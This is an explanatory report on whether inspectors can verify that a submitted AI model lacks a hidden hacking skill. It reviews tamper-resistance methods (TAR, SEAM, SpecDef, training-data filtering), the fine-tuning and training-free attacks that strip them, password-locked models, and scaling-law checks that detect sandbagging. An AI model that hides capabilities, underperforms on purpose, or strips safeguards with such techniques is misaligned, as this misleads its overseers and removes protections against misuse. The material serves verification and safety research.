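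The method exploits curvature, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as a weight moves. Suppose a single weight *w* has its best value at *w*\*, and the loss is ½*h*(*w* − *w*\*)², where *h* is the curvature. The gradient is *h*(*w* − *w*\*), so each training step with learning rate *η* multiplies the remaining distance to *w*\* by 1 − *ηh*. A learning rate of 1/*h* reaches *w*\* in one step. Between 1/*h* and 2/*h*, the weight overshoots but still gets closer with each step, and above 2/*h* every step takes it further away. In a model with many weights that share one learning rate, the direction with the largest curvature sets this limit for all of them.

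Larger curvature therefore means smaller steps and more of them. For ordinary gradient descent, a standard result guarantees a gradient no larger than *ε* after

*k* = (*L* · ‖*θ*<sub>0</sub> − *θ*\*‖ / *ε*)²

steps, where *L* is an upper limit on the curvature and ‖*θ*<sub>0</sub> − *θ*\*‖ is the distance from the starting weights to a suitable end point. Rosati and colleagues also consider increasing the distance, but a pretrained model already lies close to good weights for most tasks. Trapping the training in a bad spot is no easier, because such spots are rare in large networks and hard to find. That leaves the curvature.

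**A model with two weights.** Consider a model that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*. With an input of 1 and a target of 1, the loss is ½(*ab* − 1)². When *ab* = 1, the Hessian is

| | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|
| ***a*** | *b*² | 1 |
| ***b*** | 1 | *a*² |

and its largest curvature is *a*² + *b*². At *a* = *b* = 1 this is 2, so the largest stable step is 2/2 = 1. At *a* = 100 and *b* = 0.01 the model gives exactly the same output for every input, but the curvature is about 10,000 and the largest stable step is about 0.0002.

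Suppose an inspector tries to teach both versions a new target of 1.1, with a learning rate of 0.1. One step moves the balanced version's output from 1 to about 1.02, slightly closer to the target. The same step moves the lopsided version's output from 1 to about 101. This happens because the gradient for *b* is proportional to *a*, so *b* changes by a large amount, and *a* then multiplies that change by 100.

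A learning rate of 0.0001 would bring the lopsided version to 1.1 in a single step, so these two weights can still learn quickly at a small learning rate. But the rest of the model has to use the same rate. Suppose each version has a third weight with an ordinary curvature of 1, and is trained at half its largest stable learning rate. The third weight covers 99% of the distance to its target in 7 steps beside the balanced pair, but needs about 46,000 beside the lopsided pair. Rosati and colleagues found that many language models learn nothing at rates below about 10<sup>−6</sup>, so a large enough curvature leaves no learning rate that works.

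An inspector who notices the imbalance can remove it without any training by dividing *a* by 100 and multiplying *b* by 100. If the inspector doesn't know the factor the owner used, setting both weights to the square root of their product also restores the balanced version.

**The same change in a real model.** A language model multiplies its data by large tables of weights, or matrices. Each matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Rosati and colleagues prove that a large singular value in a single matrix can force up the curvature of the whole model. Parts of the Hessian have the form *AWC*, where *W* is a weight matrix and *A* and *C* depend on the data and on other layers. The largest curvature is then at least

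*σ*(*A*) · *σ*<sub>1</sub>(*W*) · *σ*(*C*) · cos *φ*<sub>1</sub> · cos *φ*<sub>2</sub>

where *σ*<sub>1</sub>(*W*) is the largest singular value of *W*, *σ*(*A*) and *σ*(*C*) are singular values of the other two factors, and the cosines measure how well the three line up. Unless one of the other terms is zero, the owner can raise the curvature as high as it likes by enlarging *σ*<sub>1</sub>(*W*).

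Their algorithm, SpecDef, splits a weight matrix into *W* = *U*Σ*V*<sup>T</sup>, where Σ holds the singular values and *U* and *V* hold the directions. It multiplies the largest singular values by a factor such as 10,000, which turns Σ into Σ′, and inserts an extra layer that cancels the change:

*W*′ = *U*Σ′*V*<sup>T</sup>  and  *K* = *U*ΣΣ′<sup>−1</sup>*U*<sup>T</sup>,  so that  *KW*′ = *W*

The canceling layer *K* has to sit directly beside *W*′ because most language models apply a nonlinear function between their usual layers, and a change of scale before that function usually can't be exactly undone after it. Altering the singular values this way, without changing what the model computes, is called spectral reparameterization.

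Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on a version of Llama 3.1 whose hazardous biology knowledge had been suppressed with ELM, one of the removal methods that Che and colleagues examined. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning restored the knowledge within 120 steps. When they applied SpecDef by multiplying 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers by 10,000, training broke down at every learning rate they tried. Optimizers that adjust their steps to the curvature did not prevent this when the multiplier was large enough. They can compensate for steep curvature, but SpecDef also makes the curvature change rapidly from one point to the next, so their corrections quickly become inaccurate.

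The owner applies SpecDef once, to finished weights. Changing ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights took less than 15 seconds. SpecDef adds extra layers, which can double the model's size if the owner changes every layer, but general ability is practically unaffected. Nobody can then train the modified copy on anything, harmful or not. SpecDef doesn't alter the model's answers, so it neither hides nor removes a capability. State A would first have to suppress the hacking skill by some other method, and SpecDef would then stop the inspectors from training the skill back.

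### The limits of controlling the speed of training

An inspector can easily reverse SpecDef by multiplying each enlarged matrix by its canceling layer, which recovers the original matrix. Rosati and colleagues didn't try to disguise the change, because two theorems in their paper suggest that a better disguise would not provide lasting security.

According to one theorem, only transformations of the weight matrices can raise the curvature to any level the owner chooses without changing what the model does. The input data have a maximum size, and the nonlinear functions between layers have limited slopes and curvatures, so altering these cannot raise the curvature beyond a fixed multiple of what the weights contribute. The theorem assumes a network built in the standard way, and Rosati and colleagues argue that it extends to the usual components of modern language models. It might not hold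 for a very unusual architecture.

The other theorem gives an upper limit on the number of extra layers needed to undo such a change. Suppose a model has *n* weight matrices and the largest singular value among them is *M*. An attacker can reduce this value to *M*<sup>1/*k*</sup> by inserting at most (*k* − 1) · *n* extra layers, without changing the model's answers. The attacker splits each matrix into a product of *k* matrices that share the stretching equally. For instance, three matrices that each stretch by a factor of 100 can replace one that stretches by a factor of a million. The attacker doesn't need to find the owner's canceling layers, so disguising them would not help.

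The owner gains little by choosing a larger factor, because squaring *M* only doubles the number of matrices the attacker needs to bring the stretching down to the same level. In an experiment with one altered layer, one extra layer was enough to restore training against a factor of 100,000, and three were enough against a factor of a billion. The attacker has to enlarge the model more when every layer has been altered, because moderate stretching compounds across many layers. In a small model with 360 million weights, the attacker had to make the model about four times larger to overcome a factor of 100,000, and about ten times larger for a factor of 10 million.

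A tenfold increase would deter a hobbyist, but a state with large data centers could probably manage it for a single inspection. Rosati and colleagues conclude that such barriers would not stop state actors. The repair also involves no training, which is just as important for state B. If a skill appears after the inspectors rebalance the matrices and briefly fine-tune the model, state A cannot object that the rebalancing taught the model that skill.

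The theorems give no comparable guarantee against TAR. Rosati and colleagues found that the weights of models hardened by TAR and several similar methods have singular values close to those of an ordinary model, so these methods do not work by raising the curvature. The team suspects that they instead make the loss very flat in the directions that harmful fine-tuning would take. A normal learning rate would then make little progress, while a much larger one would be unstable in steeper directions. The paper's claim that an attacker can bypass any method based on slowing convergence therefore goes further than its theorems, which concern large singular values.

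### Never learning the material

The methods described so far start from a model that already has dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data to try to prevent the model from acquiring that knowledge.

Modern training sets contain hundreds of millions of documents or more, so a careful check of each one would be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues used a cheap filter followed by a more careful one. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, and a simple program then counted those terms in every document of the training set. Documents with fewer than two went straight through. The remaining documents, about 8% of the total, went to a small language model trained to estimate the probability that a document contains dangerous material. If *n*(*d*) is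 the number of listed terms in document *d*, and *p*(*d*) is the estimated probability, the rule is

keep *d* if *n*(*d*) < 2 or *p*(*d*) < *τ*

where the developer chooses the threshold *τ*. A stricter version drops the second condition and discards every document with two or more listed terms, including a good deal of harmless biology.

The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. All had the same design and trained on 550 billion tokens of text, but one used the unfiltered data and the others used filtered data. The models trained on filtered data did poorly on questions about hazardous biology and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

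Filtering itself took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. But the owner has to filter before and during pretraining, so a state that already has a capable model would need a second full training run to get one without the filtered knowledge. A run like O'Brien and colleagues' takes about 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. That is within the range that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' draft treaty would monitor, and a leading model needs far more. An owner can produce a TAR or SEAM copy on a handful of chips, whereas a filtered copy of a leading model requires a large data center.

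The filtered models lack the dangerous knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues found that they could still use it when it was placed in the prompt, for example by a search tool. A state could therefore submit a model that genuinely fails every closed-book test, while giving the same model reference material at home. If the agreement covers what a model can do with tools, the inspectors have to test it with reference material as well.

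Hacking would probably be harder to filter out of the training data than biology. Much of the relevant biology appears in specialist papers with a distinctive vocabulary, but hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming that a strict filter would probably make the model worse at both.

### What changes when the aim is to pass an inspection

| Method | When the owner applies it | Main cost to the owner | Effect on the capability |
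|---|---|---|---|
| TAR (Tamirisa and colleagues) | After pretraining, on top of an initial safeguard | General ability | Hides it |
| SEAM (Wang and colleagues) | After pretraining | Little; a short extra training run | Hides it |
| SpecDef (Rosati and colleagues) | Once, on finished weights | No further training of that copy; up to twice the size | None; needs a separate lock |
| Data filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | Before and during pretraining | A full training run | Knowledge is missing, but the model can use it if supplied |

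An inspector is in a different position from the attacker these methods were designed to stop. TAR was designed on the assumption that an attacker would fine-tune for 1,000 to 5,000 steps and would not use a significant fraction of the pretraining compute, since anyone with that much could train an unrestricted model of their own. State B may well have the compute, but training its own model would reveal nothing about state A's. And if the inspectors fine-tune the submitted copy for so long that a model that never had the skill would also have learned to hack, success no longer shows that the skill was there to begin with. State A therefore only has to make recovering the skill take about as much training as teaching it.

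However, state A also has to make its model look ordinary. For an openly released model, a defense succeeds if fine-tuning wrecks the model, and Rosati and colleagues count a breakdown in training as a success. But an ordinary model that merely lacks a skill does not break down when someone tries to teach it, so a breakdown would give the inspectors grounds for suspicion, though it would not prove that the model had a hidden skill. TAR has a related problem, because it trains the attacked model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens, which produces gibberish. To pass for a weak model, the submitted copy would have to give plausible weak answers and then improve at a believable pace during fine-tuning, and none of the four methods trains a model to do this.

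State A can also accept more damage to the model than a company could. A company wants its released model to be useful, so a large loss of general ability defeats the purpose. State A can hand over a damaged copy if it keeps an open version for itself, though comparing fingerprints would expose the swap.

State A could get around that comparison by adding SpecDef to a password-locked model. The altered copy would still respond to the password, so state A could use the same file at home, but the inspectors' fine-tuning would fail. However, inspectors can undo this kind of hardening without training, so they should look for unusually large singular values and rebalance the matrices before they start to fine-tune.

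## How long hardened models hold out

State B would mainly have to train the model to get past TAR or SEAM, and the amount of training this takes determines how much inspectors can conclude from a failed attempt. If hardened models usually stop resisting within a few hundred steps, inspectors who train for several thousand and find nothing have some evidence that the skill is absent, but if a hardened model can resist for tens of thousands of steps, the same result is very weak evidence.

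Published figures range from a few dozen fine-tuning steps to 10,000. Researchers who built a defense usually report higher figures than those who tested it later, which accounts for much of the disagreement.

### The claims for TAR

In the early versions of their paper, from 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that attackers could not remove a TAR safeguard "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They had attacked their models in 28 ways, usually for 1,000 steps and sometimes for 5,000. After these attacks, the model hardened against biology answered an average of 31.3% of the hazardous biology questions correctly, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model.

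In the version of their paper presented at a conference in 2025, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps. They ran 26 attacks on the biology model, each lasting 500 steps by default, and its accuracy afterward averaged 35.2%. Eighteen attacks left accuracy at 30% or below, but six brought it above 50%, and the most successful reached 68%, almost the level of the undefended model. The 68% matters more to state B than the average because an inspector needs only one method that works.

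The hacking results look better for the owner. The undefended model answered 46.4% of the hacking questions correctly, while the hardened one averaged 28.6% after the attacks and reached 36% in the worst case. However, the undefended model scored only about 21 percentage points above guessing, so there was less knowledge for an attack to recover. The re-test that most changed the overall assessment also covered only the biology model, because that was the one Tamirisa and colleagues had released.

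### Running the same attacks again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of the original team's attacks on the released biology model, using that team's code. Their only change was to shuffle the training examples, which the original code always presented in the same order. They ran each attack five times, with a different order each time. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45%. In the new runs, each attack's best result was above 60%.

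The originally reported figures all fell within the range of the five runs, so the first team had reported its results correctly, but it had run each attack too few times to see how much the outcome varied. The conference version of the TAR paper averages each attack over three runs and thanks several members of Qi's team for discussions. Its more modest claim probably reflects that team's results.

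Qi and colleagues also investigated why some runs failed. The hardened model produced extremely large gradients at the start of fine-tuning, and the researchers suspect that these made the first few weight updates so large that the model stopped working. When they started with smaller steps, the error fell smoothly, and the attack recovered most of the biology knowledge in every run. TAR's resistance seems to have depended on attackers starting with steps that were too large.

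An earlier release of the same model had a simpler weakness. It scored about 25% on questions in the benchmark's prescribed plain format. Without training the model further, Qi and colleagues raised its score to more than 45% by putting the same questions in the chat format that the underlying model normally uses and reading the full answers instead of only the first letter. The later release no longer had this problem, but it reacted badly to harmless biology questions too.

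Qi and colleagues found much the same with RepNoise, an earlier defense that trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful requests into noise. Its developers had reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. In the repeated runs, the most successful attack made the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one at two of the developers' three learning rates.

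The most helpful result for state B is that training on harmless material can restore lost abilities. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on text that TAR was supposed to leave alone and that contained nothing about the forbidden subject, and the model regained most of its accuracy on the hazardous biology questions. With RepNoise, 100 harmless examples brought back much of the harmful behavior. If a hacking skill came back this way, state A could hardly object that the inspectors had taught it. But this won't always work, because Tamirisa and colleagues' fine-tuning on economics texts restored almost none of the lost biology knowledge.

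Qi and colleagues also criticize how the original results were averaged. Of the 28 attacks in the early version, 20 trained on the same collection of biology texts with different settings, and only two used low-rank adapters, which largely defeat TAR. The average therefore depends heavily on which attacks the team included.

### A standard set of attacks

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) allows defenses to be compared by running the same nine attacks on 21 openly available models. The models had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights, and five had a published defense built in. Eight of the attacks fine-tuned the model, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth disturbed the model's internal representations while it was running.

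For each pairing of a model and an attack, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most damaging one. A grader scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing the answers were. The search rejected any run that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth. The cap was needed because some attacks made a model comply with harmful requests but severely damaged its general abilities. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

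All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Average scores varied only modestly across the six kinds of harmful fine-tuning, from 0.76 to 0.84. Larger models were no more resistant in a smaller set of trials, where a model with 32 billion weights reached 0.88 and one with 70 billion reached 0.93.

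Hossain and colleagues then rebuilt seven defenses from their published descriptions and applied each to three models:

- Four of them (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left the average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two models that normally refuse harmful requests.
- CTRL and T-Vaccine ruined the Llama models, whose MMLU-Pro scores fell from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and attacks still raised average harmfulness to at least 0.70.
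- TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

Some of these methods do work against the weaker attackers they were designed for. Hossain and colleagues repeated the test with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples in the data, roughly what a company might face if a customer slipped bad examples into an ordinary fine-tuning job. Once they had tuned Booster's settings against this attack, Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, no configuration of Booster or of a variant of TAR kept the score below 0.82. The full-strength results are the relevant ones for State B's inspectors, who would choose all of their own data and run as many steps as they liked.

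### TAR's effect on general ability

The publicly released TAR model did somewhat better in TamperBench than its rebuilt version. Its worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 below the undefended model's. But before any attack, it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against 0.45 for the undefended model. About 8 percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Tamirisa and colleagues had measured a smaller loss on an easier test, from 7.5 points for the model hardened against hacking to 12.6 for the biology model.

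Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measured this trade-off throughout the attack. Their test concerns suppressed biology knowledge instead of refusals, which makes it closer to the running case. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps and checked each one every 100 steps. At each check, they multiplied the share of hazardous biology questions the model got wrong by its accuracy on general tests, and they combined these products into a score for the whole run:

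score = ∫ safety(*t*) · capability(*t*) d*t*

Here *t* is the training step, and the published scores are scaled from 0 to 1. A model scores well only if it remains useful and does not learn the hazardous material.

TAR came last, at about 0.15. An undefended Llama model of the same size scored 0.316, and two other defenses scored about the same as that, at 0.321 and 0.297. Over the run, the TAR model got only about 8% of the hazardous biology questions right, where guessing would have given 25%. It did almost as badly on the general tests, at about 14%, so it probably wasn't giving usable answers to most questions of either kind.

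The score is a flawed measure of defenses because a model that never learned much biology does well on it without any defense. Phi-3-Mini, an undefended model from Microsoft, came first. Dahlgren and Muhamed also used only 100 questions per test, so small differences between models mean little. TAR's collapse is too large to be explained by the small number of questions, and other researchers had noticed it too. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparisons because it was expensive and delicate to train, and because earlier tests had found that its models wrote poorly and lost unrelated abilities.

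A submitted copy that failed to answer ordinary questions would attract the inspectors' attention long before they began to fine-tune it.

### Getting past the defenses without training

All of these defenses aim to stop fine-tuning, and Kuo and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs to fine-tune at all. They used two well-known techniques that involve no training. One edits the weights to remove a direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing. The other starts the model's answer with a few cooperative words and lets the model continue.

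They applied these techniques to models that they had hardened themselves with TAR and SEAM. Success rates rose from under 10% in most cases to between 16% and 96%, depending on the defense, the model and the set of harmful requests. For a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, removing the refusal direction had the following effect on two of the sets:

| Defense | BeaverTails, before | BeaverTails, after | AdvBench, before | AdvBench, after |
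|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond ordinary refusal training | 13% | 85% | 5% | 97% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 0% | 96% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 4% | 62% |

SEAM added little protection because it relies on damage that training sets off, and this attack involves no training. TAR held up better, but its results are less clear. On a third set, HarmBench, the TAR model complied with 29% of harmful requests before any attack, and Kuo and colleagues report the attack's success rate as 33% in one table and 77% in another. They also trained their TAR models against simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, instead of the 64 used in the original TAR, so their models may have been weaker than the original.

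The success rates also favor the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 settings on each request and counted a success if any of them worked. But just ten settings, chosen in advance using other requests, achieved on average 85% of the full search's success rate.

Adding a simulated version of the attack to the hardening process reduced the attack's success rates by 10% to 20%. As with TAR, the defense improved once its designers prepared for a particular attack.

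### Several hundred steps, or ten thousand

The best-known estimate of how long these defenses last comes from *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review that first appeared in 2025. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary of it, papers on new defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best defenses last only several hundred when other researchers test them. Che and colleagues undid several defenses in 16 steps, and O'Brien and colleagues write that methods applied after pretraining have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen.

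Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defense can only make this take more work, and a state can put in far more work than most criminals can.

Filtering the training data makes models resist for much longer. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on text about hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, and the models still resisted substantially. These figures come from the team that built the models, but it makes sense that filtering outlasts TAR, since the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge.

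Even 300 million tokens is not much training for a state. It is about 1/1,800 of the text that the models saw in pretraining, and processing it takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations by the rule of thumb used earlier. State B could easily train for a hundred times as long, though by then it might be teaching the model biology it did not already know. O'Brien and colleagues also found that none of the defenses they tested, including filtering, withstood a shorter attack that fine-tuned the model and then gave it reference material in the prompt.

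Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering would last as long for hacking. They report that it has worked best when developers removed a whole field of science or engineering from the training data, and less well for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. Another team tried filtering on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, and found it ineffective.

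The longest-lasting resistance to fine-tuning on record comes from filtered models, which are in effect substitutes because they contain little or none of the relevant knowledge. Methods that hide a model's existing knowledge have mostly failed much sooner. If a submitted model resists 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, that is some evidence that its weights lack the skill, though state A may still have the skill in another model.

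### Why step counts are hard to compare

Researchers differ in how much text they use for each training step. The amount of text in a fine-tuning run is

tokens = steps × examples per step × tokens per example

Dahlgren and Muhamed used 8 examples per step, each with at most 2,048 tokens, so their 500 steps covered at most 8.2 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack used 20 times as many steps but at least 36 times as much text. Reporting only the number of steps leaves out this difference in the amount of text.

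The learning rate matters just as much. Standard optimizers for language models move each weight by roughly the learning rate or less per step, so a hundred steps at a rate of 10<sup>−4</sup> can move the weights about as far as 500 steps at 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. Raising the rate doesn't always speed up an attack, however, because large early steps ruined some of the attacks on TAR. Qi and colleagues fixed training at 1,000 steps and the peak learning rate at 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, and the result still depended on how quickly the rate rose and whether it later fell.

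More steps also don't necessarily mean more training material. The biology collection in Qi and colleagues' attacks contained about 6,000 examples, so 1,000 steps at 64 examples per step covered the whole collection more than ten times. Someone with ten times as many examples could run the same number of steps and show the model each example only once. Examples also vary in how closely they resemble the test questions. In Hossain and colleagues' weakened attack, 98% of the examples had nothing to do with the harmful behavior.

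Search effort is easy to overlook because a paper may report only the best or the average run. Suppose that one run in ten gets past a defense. A team that tries once will probably report that the defense held. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>

which is 41% for five runs and over 98% for 40. The model and the number of steps are the same in each case, and only the testers' persistence differs.

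Researchers also disagree about when a defense has failed. Tests of TAR measure accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but nobody has set the accuracy at which the safeguard counts as broken. TamperBench measures harmfulness and disqualifies attacks that damage the model too much. A defense that survives by ruining the attacked model would do well on both tests.

Qi and colleagues compare the problem to certifying safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. They want claims about hardened models to state the attacker's limits in the same way. Without those limits, "several hundred steps" is a rough indication of scale, and state B can't use it as a stopping point.

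### From refusals to hidden skills

TamperBench, RepNoise and the experiments by Kuo and colleagues all concern refusals. A model that refuses to explain an attack usually has the knowledge to do so, and the tester can see from the refusal that something is being withheld. State A's copy would more likely attempt the task and do it badly, which limits how much of this evidence applies to an inspection.

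Attacks that don't involve training are the least applicable to locked models. If a locked model never refuses, removing its refusal direction has no effect, and starting its answer with cooperative words only leads it to begin a poor attempt. The success rates of up to 96% therefore don't indicate how often these attacks would unlock a hidden hacking skill.

Damage from fine-tuning also skews the two kinds of test in opposite directions. A damaged model may agree to harmful requests and so look dangerous, which is why Hossain and colleagues needed their cap. In a capability test, the same damage makes the model fail, so it looks as though it never had the skill. State B would need a similar check on general ability, but its purpose would be to avoid clearing a model that State B's own fine-tuning had broken.

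The results of fine-tuning a model for hacking should also depend on the settings, because they did in tests of both knowledge and refusal. TAR's biology model looked secure or broken depending on the order of the examples and the size of the first few steps. If state B fine-tunes a submitted model once, for 500 steps, and the model doesn't get better at hacking, state B can't yet tell whether the model lacks the skill or the run failed to bring it out.

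Even the tests of knowledge don't closely match state B's question. They use multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, and models with at most 8 billion weights. To break into a network, a model has to carry out a long series of actions and recover from its mistakes. It might regain enough knowledge to answer questions about hacking but still be unable to break in, so its score on a multiple-choice test could recover long before the full skill returned.

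The defenses in these studies also came from research teams with limited computing power, who published their methods. State A could train its model against much longer simulated attacks and keep its method secret, so undoing its hardening may take more than the several hundred steps that outside testers have needed so far.

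## Comparing the submitted model with what its training compute should produce

The check that requires the fewest resources from state B involves no fine-tuning, so the model's resistance to training doesn't affect it. The inspectors take the training compute that state A declares, together with the model's date and type, and predict how well such a model should do on standard tests. Then they run the tests and measure how far the model falls short of the prediction.

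If the model does worse than predicted on nearly every test, that suggests it is a substitute or was damaged by hardening, as happens with TAR. If it does about as well as predicted on everything except hacking, the owner more likely locked its hacking ability or removed hacking material from the training data.

### From compute to expected ability

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how good a model will be from the size of its training run. Developers fit one by training several models of the same design at different sizes. A common form is

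*L* = *a*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *b*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup> + *e*

where *L* is the model's error in predicting text, *N* is its number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens it trained on. The other symbols are constants that the developer fits. Training compute *C* is roughly 6*ND*, the rule of thumb used earlier.

State B doesn't know state A's constants, and it cares about hacking, not about predicting text. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided training anything by using 77 existing models from 21 families, a family being a set of models that share a recipe and differ in size. They reduced each model's benchmark scores to three numbers, which together captured about 97% of the variation among the models. One of the three, a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80% by itself. Within a family,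 this general ability *S* rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute:

*S* ≈ *θ*<sub>*f*</sub> · log *C* + *ν*<sub>*f*</sub>

The constants *θ*<sub>*f*</sub> and *ν*<sub>*f*</sub> are specific to the family *f* and reflect how efficiently its recipe turns compute into ability. Performance on harder tasks was then an S-shaped function of the three numbers. Using only weaker models, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on tasks that require many steps. Some predictions they published in advance also held up for models released over the next few months.

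Predictions from compute alone were much worse when the team pooled the model families, because their training recipes differ so much. State B therefore needs constants fitted to state A's own family. The best evidence would be models that state A released, along with their training compute, before it had any reason to make a model look weak.

If there are no such models, the inspectors have to compare the submitted model with what other developers have achieved. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used results from thousands of models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each amount of pretraining compute. At 10<sup>24</sup> operations, that score was 56% on MMLU-Pro, the general test in TamperBench, and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems. They fitted the curves to models from one period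 and checked them on models from the next. The share of later models below the curve differed from the intended 98% by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute.

The error in predicting a single model's score can be much larger than that 2.2%, because the curve is drawn at the top 2% and almost every honest model falls below it, some far below. The same method could estimate the score that all but the bottom 2% of models reach, which is closer to what an inspector needs. But many of the models in the data are amateur modifications, and their low scores are weak evidence of how a state's best effort would perform.

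Zhang and colleagues also found that the curves for four of six benchmarks barely changed from one period to the next, while the mathematics curve kept rising. Before any post-training, pretrained models already scored close to the curve on knowledge tests, but well below it on mathematics and instruction following. Knowledge tests are therefore a good place to start. State A could attribute a poor mathematics score to weak post-training, but that explanation is less convincing for a poor knowledge score from a model trained on a large amount of text.

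### An index with dates attached

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains it, fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model with ability *C*<sub>*m*</sub> on a benchmark with difficulty *D*<sub>*b*</sub> is

*μ* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*α*<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>)</sup>)

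where the slope *α*<sub>*b*</sub> says how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. (Here *C* and *D* no longer stand for compute and data.) For example, the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model at 140 should score 25% and a model at 150 should score 72%.

The index uses only test results, so the inspectors have to work out separately what score a given amount of compute should produce. They can do this from a family of models such as Meta's Llama 2, whose four models were trained on the same amount of text, so compute rose in proportion to size. The 7-billion-weight model scores 98.4 on the index and the 70-billion-weight model scores 113.6, a gain of about 15 points for ten times the compute. A straight line between them, with compute on a logarithmic scale, puts the 34-billion model at 108.8. It actually scores 104.6,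 slightly less than the 13-billion model, although nobody was hiding its abilities.

Training recipes also improve, so the same compute produces a more capable model every year. Microsoft's Phi-4, from December 2024, used about as much compute as the largest Llama 2, released 17 months earlier, and scores 17 points higher. A prediction based on Llama 2 would have badly misled state B in state A's favor, because a submitted copy of a model like Phi-4 could have lost 17 points to sandbagging and still looked normal.

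Inspectors can correct for some of this by using the model's date. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had been gaining 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best models of the older type. The two trends were 8 points apart by February 2025, so the inspectors need to know which type they have. For a new leading model in early August 2025, the trend gives 150.1, with a 90% prediction interval from 147.4 to 153.5, which corresponds to a standard error of about 2.

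The inspectors can't use that standard error for state A's model, because the interval applies only to models that set a record on release. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came out that same week and scores 140.7. Mistral Medium 3.5, from April 2026, is about 18 points below the trend for its date. Developers often build small, cheap models, so the inspectors need to know the training compute as well as the date.

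Compute is the figure that outsiders know least about. Epoch staff note in a comment under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that there is much less compute data for closed models, especially recent ones. State B could at least use its own developers' records. The trend may also be changing. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, which evaluates AI models, found that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. A prediction based on last year's models may therefore again be too low, making the comparison too lenient.

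### A weak model or a missing skill

If the model's hacking score is low, inspectors can't tell from that alone whether the whole model is weak. Its other scores can help, because abilities tend to rise and fall together. Breaking into a network takes programming and a long series of steps, and Ruan and colleagues found that programming scores were among the best predictors of how models do on many-step tasks. A model that programs and uses tools well but cannot hack is unusual.

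The ECI formula gives a way to measure how unusual. The inspectors estimate the model's general ability from every benchmark except those on hacking, then compute the hacking score that this ability predicts. They have to leave out Cybench, a hacking benchmark that Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists among the index's sources, since otherwise the low score would lower the prediction too. Epoch models the ordinary scatter around a predicted score *μ* as

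standard deviation = 2*σ*<sub>*b*</sub> √(*μ*(1 − *μ*))

where *σ*<sub>*b*</sub> is the benchmark's own noise level. As an illustration, take a hacking test with the same difficulty and slope as ARC-AGI and a noise level of 0.1. A model at 150 on everything else should score 72%, give or take 9 points. If it scores 45%, it is three standard deviations low.

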